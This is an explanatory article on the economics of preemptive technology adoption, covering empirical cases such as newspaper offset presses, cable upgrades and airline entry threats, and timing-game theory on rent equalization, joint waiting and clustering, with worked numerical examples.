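# Preemptive technology adoption: why firms adopt early when they expect rivals to

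## What it means to adopt a technology because rivals are expected to

Preemptive technology adoption means starting to use a new technology earlier than a firm otherwise would, to keep a rival from adopting it first. Economists have studied it since the early 1980s, first with mathematical models of two competing firms and later with industry records and experiments. Much of the interest comes from the possibility that two firms that would both prefer to wait will each buy early because each expects the other to. Each firm can then cite the other's purchase as proof that it had to hurry.

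Delay is more common than early adoption. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe 2002), a survey of the theory, gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking that dates from 1949. The first major American producer to adopt it did so in 1964, and four years later only 12.2 percent of the country's steel capacity used it. By 1980 the share was 80 percent. Firms wait because equipment tends to get cheaper and better and because they can learn for free from another firm's trial, whereas the motive to preempt rivals pushes them to adopt earlier.

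### Two newspapers and a printing press

In the mid-1960s, two daily newspapers in an American town might both have printed by letterpress, a nineteenth-century method in which metal plates press the text onto the page. A newer method, offset printing, started from a photographic negative and gave much sharper pictures, which advertisers liked. Genesove (1999), in *The Adoption of Offset Presses in the Daily Newspaper Industry*, describes what the change involved. In 1972 an offset press for a paper selling 50,000 to 100,000 copies cost about $1.2 million, roughly a tenth of a year's revenue, and conversion added a couple of hundred thousand dollars. Installation took about two years because the old presses had to keep running. The new press would then last fifteen to forty years, and a publisher who regretted buying it would find only a poor second-hand market.

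Publishers had a reason to wait, because offset presses were getting faster. The leading manufacturer's first newspaper offset press, in 1960, printed at most 12,000 copies an hour; its 1963 model could print 30,000 and its 1970 model 60,000. A publisher who waited could do the same job with fewer machines and fewer crews. But newspaper reading is a habit, and readers who switch to a rival for its better pictures may not come back when their old paper catches up. In *On the diffusion of new technology*, Reinganum (1981) wrote more generally that a firm that adopts before its rival can expect substantial profits at the rival's expense, while a firm that waits gives up profit but may pay less for the technology.

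Adoption is a firm's decision to put a technology to use, usually at a cost it cannot recover. In the newspaper example, the first paper to install an offset press is the leader and the other is the follower. Business stealing is the part of the leader's gain that the follower loses, such as the revenue from a subscriber who switches papers. A rent is the extra profit a firm earns from an advantage, such as being the only paper in town with sharp pictures. Preemption is buying the press sooner than a paper otherwise would, to keep its rival from being first.

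Genesove distinguishes business stealing from preemption, which are easy to confuse. Even if the rival could never buy an offset press, the publisher would have a reason to buy one, because it would please existing readers and win over some of the rival's. Economists call this the stand-alone incentive. The preemption incentive is the additional urgency from the loss the publisher would suffer if the rival bought first. Only this incentive depends on what the publisher expects the rival to do.

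Some of the evidence from newspapers fits preemption. Genesove followed American dailies from 1964, when about 6 percent used offset printing, to 1977, when two-thirds did. In towns with a single paper, small papers adopted before large ones, as one would expect when the early presses were slow. In the 62 towns with two competing papers, the order reversed, and the smaller paper adopted about four years after the larger. A strong preemption incentive could explain the reversal, because a large paper has more to lose from coming second. The smaller papers' poor prospects could also explain it. The number of two-paper towns halved over the period, and a paper that may soon close has little reason to buy a press built to last decades.

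To distinguish between the explanations, Genesove looked at towns where one newspaper had closed before the survivor adopted. The closure made the survivor's future safer, so it should have adopted sooner if fear of closing had been delaying it, or later if fear of its rival had been hurrying it. Survivors were less likely to adopt, which favors preemption, but the estimate was only marginally significant, at the 13 percent level. Under the theory, the larger paper in a two-paper town should also adopt earlier than a single paper of the same size, but the larger papers did not. The case illustrates the dilemma but is weak evidence that publishers acted on it.

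### Four reasons a rival's plans can matter

A publisher who hears that a rival paper is getting prices for presses might respond for different reasons. The first paper to adopt may gain a lasting advantage, for example by winning readers who switch once and then stay. A paper that falls behind may lose out, which can happen even when the leader gains nothing lasting. In *The Innovation Race*, a study of Italian firms, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) treat the fear of falling behind as the direct competitive motive. They also consider a learning motive, since a rival's decision to adopt reveals something about what the rival knows. Finally, the technology may be worth buying immediately whatever anyone else does, in which case the news about the rival doesn't affect the decision.

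| Why the rival's adoption matters | What the firm wants to do | Does a change in belief change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| A prize for being first | Act before the rival | Yes. Expecting the rival sooner brings the firm's own date forward |
| A loss from being left behind | Match the rival | Yes. The firm adopts if it expects the rival to, and can otherwise wait |
| Information about whether the technology works | Act after the rival | Yes, in either direction |
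| None: adoption pays regardless | Adopt on its own schedule | No |

The chance to learn from a rival can delay a firm's adoption or encourage it. A firm that expects its rival to try the technology next year has a reason to wait and see how well it works. Hoppe describes models in which the first adoption reveals the technology's quality to everybody, so each firm prefers that another go first and the whole industry may delay adoption. Once the rival has adopted and prospered, the waiting firm has a reason to follow. Neither response is preemption, although a firm that quickly follows a successful rival can look to outsiders much like one that fears losing a race.

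### Equilibrium, complements and substitutes

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each firm, such that no firm could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Every firm can be worse off in an equilibrium than it would be under some other outcome. A market can also have more than one equilibrium.

Suppose each of the two publishers must decide whether to buy a press now or wait, without knowing the other's decision. The profits, which are invented for illustration, come out in one of these three ways.

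| | Both wait | Only one buys | Both buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 10 each | Buyer 9, other 4 | 7 each |
| Racing | 10 each | Buyer 12, other 6 | 5 each |
| Buying regardless | 10 each | Buyer 12, other 4 | 7 each |

With the "matching" profits, a publisher who expects the rival to wait should wait too (10 against 9), and one who expects the rival to buy should buy (7 against 4). Both waiting and both buying are therefore equilibria. Each publisher would rather both waited, but one who puts the chance of the rival buying above one in four does better on average by buying. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, meaning that if both publishers hold it, they act in a way that makes it true.

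With the "buying regardless" profits, both publishers also buy presses, but for a different reason. Buying is more profitable whether the rival waits (12 against 10) or buys (7 against 4), so it is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does. Each publisher earns 7 but would have earned 10 if both had waited, so rivalry lowers their profits. Their expectations about each other don't affect their decisions, however, so reassuring them about the rival's plans would change nothing. An observer who saw only the two new presses could not tell this case from "matching".

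With the "racing" profits, if neither newspaper chooses at random, one buys and the other holds off, and each would prefer to be the buyer. Real firms also choose when to adopt, and the wish to be the buyer makes the first adoption happen earlier. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that with two firms, the threat of preemption can keep moving the first adoption earlier until the leader and follower get the same total payoff. They also found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms adopting late can be an equilibrium. Genesove doubted that newspapers could sustain such a delay, because it depends on responding immediately to a rival's move and a press took two years to install.

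Economists call choices strategic complements when a rival's adoption raises a firm's own gain from adopting, and strategic substitutes when it lowers that gain. Under "matching", a publisher that buys loses 1 if its rival waits and gains 3 if its rival buys, so the choices are complements. Under "racing", a publisher that buys gains 2 if its rival waits and loses 1 if its rival buys, so they are substitutes. A hospital can face either situation. The Strategic Management Society's *SMJ research shows how organizations evaluate whether to imitate or differentiate* describes a study of American hospitals that had to choose between imitating a competitor and differentiating themselves after the competitor bought a robotic surgery system.

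The standard models of preemption treat rivals' adoption decisions as closer to substitutes than complements, since the first adopter gains more than the second. Expecting a rival to adopt can therefore speed a firm up, even where seeing the rival adopt would slow it down. The newspaper records show some evidence of this slowing. Once one paper in a town had switched to offset printing, the other became markedly less likely to switch in any given year.

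### Anticipation and selection

Competition can also spread a technology even if no one anticipates anything. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving. If the gasoline were on another road, the pattern of travel would be different, even though each traveler had taken the same road as before. Among firms, this process is called selection, and it changes the mix of firms because some grow while others shrink or close. A firm that anticipates its rivals changes its own conduct because of what it expects them to do, before any loss has occurred.

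Anticipation can spread a technology faster than selection does. Selection takes a while because some firms must first fail or at least lose ground, but firms that expect their rivals to adopt can all do so before any of them goes out of business.

Researchers can sometimes separate change inside firms from change in which firms survive. *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* (Backus, 2019) does this for American ready-mix concrete plants, which were more productive in more competitive markets. It finds no evidence that selection, the exit of less productive plants, explains the difference, even though about a third of plants disappear between one five-year census and the next. The plants themselves seemed to respond to competition. Such change within firms means that selection can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't establish that managers looked ahead, because a plant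 may improve after it has already lost customers.

Cable television is a closer example. Between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s, American cable companies spent billions of dollars converting one-way systems to two-way ones. Some served cities that owned an electric utility and might therefore build a cable system. Seamans found in *Entry Deterrence and New Technology Deployment in Cable Tv Markets* that companies upgraded 20 percent faster on average in those cities, and that the effect disappeared when a state passed a law restricting the city's ability to enter. The threat of entry alone appears to have led companies to make a large investment earlier, before they had lost any customers to a city system. The published version, *Fighting City Hall* (2012), used data on more than 3,000 systems and found that where companies hurried to upgrade, they were then slower to sell the new products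 that the upgrade made possible. Customer demand is unlikely to explain that combination. However, the companies were probably trying to keep a competitor out altogether, which is somewhat different from a contest between two established firms considering the same technology.

Airlines clearly cut prices when they expect a rival to enter. In *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2005) studied 704 routes on which Southwest Airlines, a low-fare carrier, had begun to serve the airports at both ends without yet flying between them. Once Southwest served both airports, its chance of starting the route rose from close to zero to 18.5 percent a quarter. By the time it did start, the established airlines' fares had already fallen 17 percent, more than half of the eventual 29 percent drop. But an airline can reverse a fare cut the next month, while adding capacity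 costs more and is more like adopting a technology. Goolsbee and Syverson found at best weak signs that the airlines changed their capacity in response to the threat. Large firms do act on what they expect a competitor to do, but it is harder to show that they will spend money they cannot recover.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can show which conditions lead firms to rush to adopt and which lead them to wait for one another, but not which conditions hold in a particular industry.

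In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows whether waiting would have been better, and can see whether beliefs alone change what people do. But the stakes are small and the participants are seldom firms. Cullen and colleagues consider it largely an open question whether the coordination seen in such experiments carries over to serious business decisions.

Industry records show when firms actually bought a technology, but two rivals may adopt together because the same rise in demand reached both. Separating the motives for adoption usually requires a model of the industry and reliance on its assumptions. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Schmidt-Dengler, 2006) estimated such a model for hospitals buying MRI scanners. It attributed most of competition's effect on adoption dates to business stealing, and a small but significant share to preemption.

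Field experiments randomly vary what firms believe about their competitors, so they can show that these beliefs cause a response. They are less good at showing why firms respond, because news that rivals have adopted a technology suggests both that the rivals are a greater threat and that the technology is worth adopting. Some experiments also measure only plans to adopt. Cullen and colleagues found an effect on firms' plans for robots but no significant effect on their plans for AI.

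Surveys record the reasons managers give, so they can show how widespread the fear of falling behind is and how often managers mention it alongside cost or quality. But a manager who names competitors may be giving the real reason or a respectable excuse, and the answer does not show when the firm would have adopted the technology if it had expected its rivals to wait.

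## Theory: the race between two firms

The two newspaper publishers had to choose when to adopt a machine as well as which one. Economists model the choice of date as a timing game, in which each player decides when to make a single irreversible move. Reinganum studied firms that commit to their adoption dates at the outset, while Fudenberg and Tirole studied firms that can watch each other and respond. With identical profits and prices, this difference can move the first adoption by several years.

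### What a year of waiting is worth

Suppose two identical firms each earn $4 million a year with the old technology. If only one firm has the new technology, it earns $10 million a year and its rival, the laggard, earns $2 million. Once both have it, each earns $5 million. The equipment costs $100 million today, and its price falls continuously at 10 percent a year. The firms discount future money continuously at the same rate.

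These invented figures satisfy the conditions that Hoppe gives for Reinganum's model. The lone adopter earns the most and the laggard the least, and each firm earns more when both have the new technology than when neither does. The first firm to adopt also gains more (6 a year, from 4 to 10) than the second (3 a year, from 2 to 5). Hoppe notes that a standard textbook model, in which two firms choose how much to produce, has these properties.

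A firm that puts off a purchase keeps the interest on its money and pays a lower price later. At these rates, a year's delay saves about 20 percent of the current cost. It also forgoes a year's gain from the technology. The best date is the one at which the two are equal:

*yearly gain = (discount rate + rate of cost decline) × current cost*

*Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* (Hendricks, 1992) uses this rule for the second adopter in a model whose cost falls in the same way. In the example, the second adopter gains 3 a year, so it waits until the cost has fallen to 15, in year 19.0. A firm that gains 6 a year adopts when the cost reaches 30, in year 12.0. That date reflects only the stand-alone incentive, so any earlier adoption by the firm is due to preemption.

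### Dates fixed in advance

In Reinganum's model, each firm precommits to an adoption date at the start and cannot react to the other. In equilibrium, one firm adopts in year 12.0 and the other in year 19.0, but the model does not determine which firm goes first. A firm's payoff is its future profits minus what it pays for the equipment, all discounted to year 0. The leader's payoff is 41.5 and the follower's is 36.25. If the technology had never existed, each would have earned 4 a year forever, which is worth 40.

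The follower would rather be the leader, but under precommitment it cannot make the leader hold back by adopting first, because the leader's date is fixed at year 12.0. If the follower adopted a day before the leader, the leader would still adopt on schedule, and the follower would have paid 30 for the equipment in exchange for one day alone with it. That is worth only 34, so the follower does better to wait until year 19.0.

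Economists have disagreed about why identical firms adopt at different times. The abstract of Reinganum's companion article, *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (1981), attributes the spread in adoption dates "purely to strategic behavior". *Timing of Technology Adoption and Product Market Competition* (Milliou and Petrakis, 2009) credits Quirmbach with a different explanation, that the second adopter gains less than the first and the cost keeps falling. The example supports Quirmbach, because the two dates come from applying the rule for a single firm to gains of 6 and 3, and neither firm is trying to outmaneuver the other. A gap between two firms' adoption dates is therefore not evidence of a race.

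Precommitment is a strong assumption, because most firms can at least postpone an order. Milliou and Petrakis point out that a firm will stick to its date only if changing plans is prohibitively expensive, or if it learns of its rival's move too late to use the information. Some large projects come close to the first case, since a company that has poured foundations and signed contracts may have to carry on whatever its competitor does.

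### When each firm can react

Fudenberg and Tirole assumed that a firm sees its rival adopt and can respond immediately. They also required each firm's plan to make sense at every point in the game, which rules out threats that a firm would not want to carry out. For example, a firm whose rival has just adopted in year 10 would wait until year 19.0, when buying pays, rather than buy in year 12.

Once the second firm's response is predictable, three payoffs describe the whole contest, each depending on the date *t* of the first adoption:

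- The leader's payoff, *L(t)*, goes to a firm that adopts alone at *t*. It earns 4 a year until *t*, then 10 until year 19.0, then 5.
- The follower's payoff, *F(t)*, goes to the other firm. It earns 4 until *t*, then 2 until year 19.0, when it pays 15 for the equipment and earns 5 from then on.
- The joint payoff, *M(t)*, goes to each firm if both adopt at *t*. They earn 4 until *t* and 5 afterwards.

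The formulas are short if *x* stands for the fraction of the original price that remains at date *t*. Because the price falls at the same rate as the firms discount money, *x* is also the value today of one dollar received at *t*. For any first adoption up to year 19.0,

*L = 32.5 + 60x − 100x²*

*F = 42.25 − 20x*

*M = 40 + 10x − 100x²*

After year 19.0 the second firm responds to an adoption by adopting at once, so *L* and *F* both equal *M*.

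| Year of first adoption | Cost then | Leader | Follower | Each, if both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −7.5 | 22.25 | −50 |
| 4.3 | 65 | 29.25 | 29.25 | 4.25 |
| 8.0 | 45 | 39.25 | 33.25 | 24.25 |
| 12.0 | 30 | 41.5 | 36.25 | 34 |
| 16.1 | 20 | 40.5 | 38.25 | 38 |
| 19.0 | 15 | 39.25 | 39.25 | 39.25 |
| 30.0 | 5 | 40.25 | 40.25 | 40.25 |

Suppose one firm plans to adopt in year 12.0, the leader's best date. Its rival can adopt a day earlier and collect almost all of the 41.5, because the first firm will then postpone its purchase to year 19.0. Expecting this, the first firm would adopt a day before its rival. Each move to an earlier date reduces the leader's payoff slightly, because the equipment is more expensive, but leading still pays more than following. The incentive to preempt disappears only where *L* equals *F*. Setting the formulas equal gives *x* = 0.65, which is year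 4.3 and a cost of 65. (The other solution, *x* = 0.15, is year 19.0, when the second firm would follow immediately.) Before year 4.3 a firm would rather be the follower, so neither firm tries to adopt earlier than that.

The first adoption therefore comes in year 4.3 and the second still comes in year 19.0. Each firm is equally likely to lead, and both end up with 29.25, an outcome called rent equalization. The leader earns five times as much as its rival for almost fifteen years, but the high price it pays for the equipment cancels out this advantage. When it buys, waiting another year would save it about 13 and cost it 6.

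The race leaves both firms worse off. By adopting in year 4.3, the leader gets 12.25 less than it would with the exclusive right to go first, a loss that economists call rent dissipation. The follower gets 7 less than under precommitment because it falls behind almost eight years sooner. In present value, the two firms together gain 23 in extra profit from the technology and spend 44.5 on it.

A race to adopt can harm both firms and still benefit the public, because customers may gain what the firms lose. Milliou and Petrakis compared the adoption dates that firms choose with the dates that would be best for firms and consumers together. In their model, the first adoption comes too early when firms can react to each other and sell close substitutes. When the products differ enough, firms adopt too late even though they are racing.

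### Refusing to race

A firm that declines to go first does no worse in this model than one that races. The follower's payoff rises with the date of the first adoption, so a firm that always lets its rival lead gets at least 29.25, which is what the winner of the race gets. If the rival knew that the firm would never go first, the rival could safely wait until year 12.0, and the firm would get 36.25. Hoppe observes more generally that both firms may be better off if one can credibly promise not to preempt the other.

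A binding commitment by one firm to lead would also restore the payoffs of 41.5 and 36.25. If that firm could irrevocably schedule its adoption for year 12.0, the other would have no reason to adopt before it. *To Commit or Not to Commit in Product-Innovation Timing Games* (Sun, 2025) compares this one-sided commitment with full precommitment and with the race, for new products whose quality improves over time.

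A promise not to go first stops being believable as the equipment gets cheaper. By year 8.0, leading is worth 39.25 and following 33.25, so a firm that had promised to hold back would want to break its word. Both firms can foresee this in year 4.3. A firm loses nothing by being beaten in that year, but it is under pressure to adopt because both know that a race to adopt would follow if neither moved.

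### Waiting together

If the lone adopter instead earns 8 a year and the other figures stay the same, the follower's payoff and the joint payoff do not change, but the leader's payoff becomes *35.5 + 40x − 100x²*. The undercutting argument still applies. Leading and following now have equal payoffs in year 8.0, when the cost is 45, and each firm gets 33.25 in a race.

In a second, much later outcome, both firms wait until the cost is very low and then buy together, and each gains 1 a year (from 4 to 5). By the rule for a single firm, the best time to do this is year 30.0, when the cost reaches 5. Each firm then gets 40.25, slightly more than if the technology had never existed. Fudenberg and Tirole found that this joint late adoption could be an equilibrium.

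Suppose a firm is sure that its rival will wait until year 30.0 unless somebody adopts sooner. The firm's most profitable early date is year 16.1, when the cost is 20. Its rival would respond in year 19.0, leaving the firm less than three years alone with the technology. Adopting in year 16.1 is therefore worth 39.5, less than the 40.25 from waiting. Adopting between years 19.0 and 30.0 doesn't help either, because the rival would follow at once and both would pay more for their equipment than if they had waited. Neither firm therefore has a reason to adopt before year 30.0.

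With a lone-adopter profit of 10, joint waiting fails the same test. A firm that adopts first does so in year 12.0, almost seven years before its rival responds, and gets 41.5, more than the 40.25 it would get from joint waiting. Each firm would still prefer joint waiting to the race, which yields only 29.25, but neither could trust the other to wait.

| | Lone adopter earns 10 | Lone adopter earns 8 |
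|---|---|---|
| First adoption in a race | Year 4.3 | Year 8.0 |
| Each firm's payoff in a race | 29.25 | 33.25 |
| Each firm's payoff from waiting until year 30.0 | 40.25 | 40.25 |
| Most that a firm can get by breaking ranks | 41.5 | 39.5 |
| Is joint waiting an equilibrium? | No | Yes |

Firms' ability to react to each other starts the race, because a firm that adopts first can count on its rival to hold back, but it also protects joint waiting, because a firm that adopts early can expect its rival to respond. If the rival were committed to year 30.0 and could not respond, even a firm with a lone-adopter profit of 8 would adopt early, in year 16.1. It would have the technology to itself for fourteen years and get 42.5. This incentive to adopt early is why joint adoption cannot occur in Reinganum's model. Hendricks describes joint waiting as likely when the follower would respond to an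 early adoption without a long delay.

### When early adoption is self-fulfilling and when it is forced

Early adoption is forced if a firm can earn more by leading, at a date of its choice, than each firm earns from the best joint adoption. The firms cannot both be right to expect the other to wait, because a firm that expected this would adopt first. If waiting for joint adoption earns at least as much as leading, early adoption is self-fulfilling. The firms race if they expect a race, and they wait if they expect each other to wait. In the example, the dividing line is a lone-adopter profit of exactly 9 a year.

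A forced race differs from the dominant strategy in the newspaper example, where each publisher bought a press whatever it believed about the other. With a lone-adopter profit of 10, a firm's choice still depends on what it believes about its rival. If it were certain that its rival would wait until year 30.0, it would adopt in year 12.0 instead of year 4.3. The race is forced because the two firms together cannot sustain that belief.

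This affects which remedies could work. In the self-fulfilling case, two firms heading for a race might avoid it by convincing each other that they intend to wait, since each would then prefer to wait. In the forced case, they would also need a penalty or an enforceable contract that made breaking an agreement to wait worth less than 40.25.

*Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (Steg 2018) gives a general procedure for finding the dates at which firms cannot avoid preemption. It applies to equilibria in which identical firms expect equal payoffs at every stage, provided that moving simultaneously is never the best outcome. The procedure takes the smaller of the leader's and the follower's payoffs at each date. No firm can expect more in equilibrium than the highest value this smaller payoff will reach. If the leader's payoff from adopting now exceeds that limit, a firm will adopt.

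With a lone-adopter profit of 10, each firm can initially expect at most 40.25, the payoff from adopting together in year 30.0. Leading pays more than that from year 8.9 to year 16.7, so both firms would try to adopt first once year 8.9 arrives. Knowing this, they can expect at most 34.0, the follower's payoff in that year. But leading already pays more than 34.0 from year 5.6, so somebody must adopt by then. Repeating this reasoning moves the deadline to year 4.7, then to year 4.4, and eventually to year 4.3. This is the undercutting argument in larger steps. With a lone-adopter profit of 8, leading never pays more than 39.5, which is less than the 40.25 from adopting together, so the process never begins.

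A lone adopter's profit depends partly on how the two firms compete. Milliou and Petrakis find that being the only adopter becomes a larger advantage as the firms' products become closer substitutes, but that tougher competition also lowers profits both before and after adoption. When firms fix their adoption dates in advance, these effects together cause the first adopter's incentive to weaken and then strengthen as the products become more alike, so tougher competition does not always lead to earlier adoption.

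When both outcomes are possible, predicting which one will occur requires a further argument. Fudenberg and Tirole regarded joint waiting until the best date as the reasonable prediction, because both firms prefer it to every other equilibrium. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, describe the same argument in terms of a focal point, an outcome that people can settle on without communicating because it stands out. But in the example, joint adoption at any date from year 19.9 to year 30.0 is an equilibrium, and year 30.0 stands out only because it pays the most. Experiments are needed to test whether people actually coordinate on it.

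Firms may also only partly trust each other to wait. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, found equilibria that Fudenberg and Tirole had missed, in which the firms plan to adopt together late but each thinks the other might adopt at any moment. That small risk makes each firm indifferent between waiting and going first, so each is willing to adopt early with the probability its rival expects. If a lone adopter's profit is 8 and the firms begin to suspect each other in year 12.0, there is about a 62 percent chance that one firm adopts between years 12.0 and 16.1. If neither does, both adopt in year 19.9. Each firm's expected payoff is 38.5, which is more than in a full race but less than under mutual trust.

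### Two firms moving at the same moment

The race result leaves open what the firms do in year 4.3. Exactly one of them should adopt. If both do, each gets 4.25, the worst outcome available at that date. But the firms are identical, so neither can tell whether it should be the one to adopt.

Randomizing, the usual solution for identical players, doesn't work here if a strategy is an ordinary probability distribution over dates. The leader's payoff is still rising in year 4.3, so a firm will adopt then only if it expects its rival to adopt almost immediately otherwise. In the 2016 paper on discrete and continuous time, Steg notes that the rival would have to adopt at a rate at least equal to the rate of increase in *L* divided by the gap between *L* and *F*. In the example, that rate is about 17 a year one month after the crossing point, an average wait of about three weeks. One day after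 the crossing point, it is more than 500 a year, and it grows without limit as the gap shrinks to zero. Rates that high would make the rival certain to adopt at the crossing point itself, so both firms would adopt together, which neither wants.

In continuous time, a firm can't plan to move at the moment right after its rival fails to, because there is always another moment between any two. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2016) instead has each firm choose a date to invest if neither has done so before then. The firm with the earlier date invests as planned, and the other reconsiders. This identifies the leader whenever the two dates differ, but identical firms can still choose the same date.

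Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late than Early*, acknowledged that continuous-time models had no completely satisfactory way to handle simultaneous moves. They assumed that if both firms try to adopt at the same time, chance picks one of them. This could represent a patent office that must choose between two applications, or an unpredictable delay between deciding and adopting, so that two simultaneous decisions rarely take effect together. Smirnov and Wait also let chance pick a firm, and then let the other decide again. These rules keep the models simple, but they assume away the danger that both firms will adopt at the same time.

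Fudenberg and Tirole kept the danger. They treated each instant as if the firms could play an unlimited number of rapid rounds within it. In every round each firm adopts with some probability, and the rounds continue until somebody does. The right probability makes a firm indifferent between trying to lead and letting its rival go first:

*probability = (L − F) / (L − M)*

If the firms somehow reached year 8.0 without either adopting, each would adopt with probability 0.4 in every round. One time in four, the first adoption would be a collision, with both firms adopting at once and getting 24.25 each. Otherwise one would lead and the other would follow. On average each firm would get 33.25, the same as a follower, so the risk of a collision would cancel the advantage of leading. At year 4.3, where *L* equals *F*, the probability of adopting in a round and the chance of a collision both fall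 to zero, but one firm still adopts because the number of rounds is unlimited.

Fudenberg and Tirole motivated this device with a simpler game in which two players may grab a dollar, but they did not formally derive it from a version of the adoption game with separate periods. Steg supplied that proof. If firms can adopt only on certain dates, such as the first of each month, there is exactly one equilibrium in which both firms use the same strategy. As the dates get closer together, its outcome approaches the one Fudenberg and Tirole described, in which the first adoption occurs when leading and following are equally profitable and each firm is equally likely to lead. In other equilibria, the firms alternate as the one that would adopt, and the outcomes can depend on how the dates are spaced.

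When time comes in periods, however short, the same proof rules out joint waiting until year 30.0 in any equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Tirole required. A firm that adopts one period before the agreed date has the technology to itself for that period, because its rival can't respond until the next one. Each firm therefore wants to go slightly early and expects the other to do the same, so the agreement unravels backward from that date. Joint waiting survives only if reactions are instantaneous or if firms ignore gains below some small size.

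The gain from adopting first grows with the time the other firm takes to respond. Suppose a lone adopter's profit is 8 and a firm needs one month to respond after seeing its rival's equipment running. The rival can then get at most about 40.26 by adopting first, against 40.25 from waiting, and a manager might well not bother. If the response takes two years, a firm that adopts in year 25.6 gets about 40.6. The gain still looks small because it is discounted to year 0, but valued in year 25.6 it is about 4.5, more than a full year's profit under the old technology. Joint waiting is therefore most plausible where a firm can quickly see a rival adopt and quickly do the same, which supports Genesove's doubt about newspapers, whose presses took two years to install.

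## Theory: many firms, uncertain rivals and other reasons to follow

In a two-firm race, the second firm to adopt has no rival left to preempt, so it can wait for the technology's price to fall. With three firms, two are still competing after the first adoption, and each would rather be second than third. This contest for second place affects when the first adoption happens. It can also lead two rivals to adopt on the same day, even if they haven't agreed to and neither has made a mistake.

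### Three firms and two adoptions at once

*Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) models firms that earn nothing from a new market until they invest in it. In one of its numerical examples, investing costs 20,000 at the start, the cost falls continuously at 24 percent a year, and firms discount future money at 10 percent. Each adopter earns 440 a year while it is alone, 300 when there are two and 150 when there are three.

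The last of the three firms has no one to race, so it follows the rule for a single firm and waits until 34 percent of the current cost equals 150, which happens in year 15.9. Before that, two firms race for second place. The winner will earn 300 a year until year 15.9 and the loser will earn nothing, so each tries to adopt earlier than the other until second place is no better than third. The second adoption therefore happens in year 11.0.

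A firm that wanted the market to itself would have to adopt before year 11.0. No firm wants to, because waiting at that point saves almost 490 a year in costs, while a lone adopter earns only 440. The first adoption can't come later either, because every firm would then rather adopt than risk being last. Two firms therefore adopt together in year 11.0, even though each reduces the other's profit.

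If two adopters earn 240 each instead of 300, second place is worth less, so the race for it ends later, with the second firm adopting in year 12.4. Having the market to itself until then is worth the extra cost of adopting earlier, so the first firm adopts in year 10.5.

| Yearly profit per adopter, with one, two and three adopters | First adoption | Second adoption | Third adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
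| 440, 300 (only two firms in the market) | Year 10.1 | Year 13.0 | None |
| 440, 300, 150 | Year 11.0 | Year 11.0 | Year 15.9 |
| 440, 240, 150 | Year 10.5 | Year 12.4 | Year 15.9 |

Adding a rival can delay the first adoption. In this example, a third competitor moves it from year 10.1 to year 11.0 and brings the second adoption forward by two years.

All three firms get the same total payoff, worth 216 today. It stays at 216 whether two adopters earn 240 or 300 each, because the firms spend the difference on adopting earlier. Rent equalization thus extends to any number of firms, but only because a firm that has not yet adopted loses nothing when others do. A newspaper still using letterpress, by contrast, could lose readers to a rival's sharper pictures. When early adoptions hurt the firms still waiting, those firms' payoffs depend on when the adoptions happened. Fudenberg and Tirole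 had already illustrated why rent equalization may then fail with more than two firms.

With more firms, larger groups can adopt at once. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler give an example with five firms in which the firms all adopt at different times if three adopters earn 300 each. At 308 each, the second and third adoptions coincide, and at 316, the first three do. Adoptions cluster when an additional adopter reduces profits only slightly. If the market has room for only some of the firms, the race can use up all the gains, because the firms that adopt must end up no better off than those that never do.

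These results make industry records harder to interpret. Several studies, of technologies including automated machine tools, cash machines and supermarket scanners, found that a rival's adoption made the remaining firms adopt sooner. They attributed this to firms learning from each other or benefiting from each other's adoption. But preemption alone could produce the most extreme form of this pattern, where several firms adopt at once. If researchers know that firms are racing, they can use such a cluster to put an upper limit on what a lone adopter could have earned. However, many datasets record only the year of adoption, so it is hard to tell simultaneous adoptions from those a few months apart.

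### What doubt about a rival does to the race

The race also depends on each firm being sure that its rival is able and willing to adopt first. Hendricks removed this certainty by assuming that some firms are innovators and others are imitators, and that each firm knows only its own type. An imitator lacks the equipment or skilled staff to adopt first, but it can copy a rival that has already adopted.

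In the earlier two-firm example with a lone-adopter profit of 10, the first adoption came in year 4.3. A firm adopted then because it expected its rival to adopt a moment later. If year 4.3 passed without an adoption, a firm that had expected an innovator to adopt by then would conclude that its rival was an imitator. It would then wait until year 12.0, the best date for a leader. Knowing this, an innovator has a reason to delay and pass for an imitator.

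In Hendricks's equilibrium, innovators do nothing for a while and then adopt at random dates. Each moment without an adoption makes both firms more confident that the other is an imitator. The chance of an adoption at any moment is just high enough to make an innovator indifferent between moving and waiting:

*gain from waiting = chance that the rival adopts × (leader's payoff − follower's payoff)*

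Applying this rule to the two-firm example gives the following results.

| Chance that the rival is an imitator | Earliest date at which a firm might adopt | Expected payoff of an innovator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 4.3 | 29.25 |
| 1 percent | Year 4.4 | 29.8 |
| 10 percent | Year 5.0 | 32.0 |
| 30 percent | Year 5.9 | 35.1 |
| 50 percent | Year 6.9 | 37.4 |
| 100 percent | Year 12.0 | 41.5 |

Even the smallest doubt leaves the firms better off than a full race would. The leader also earns more than the follower, so rent equalization fails. But Hendricks shows that the outcome approaches the original race as the doubt disappears, so a tiny doubt brings only a tiny gain. With a 10 percent doubt, an innovator keeps less than a quarter of the profit it would lose in a full race, and if both firms are innovators, there is an even chance that one adopts by year 5.2. Hendricks also shows that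 a small doubt can delay adoption for a long time when the cost of the technology is falling fast.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea. Hendricks cites work by McKelvey and Palfrey on a similar game, in which theory predicts that the first player will end the game immediately, but this happened in only 37 of 662 games. The results fit a model in which players think there is a small chance that their opponent will never move first.

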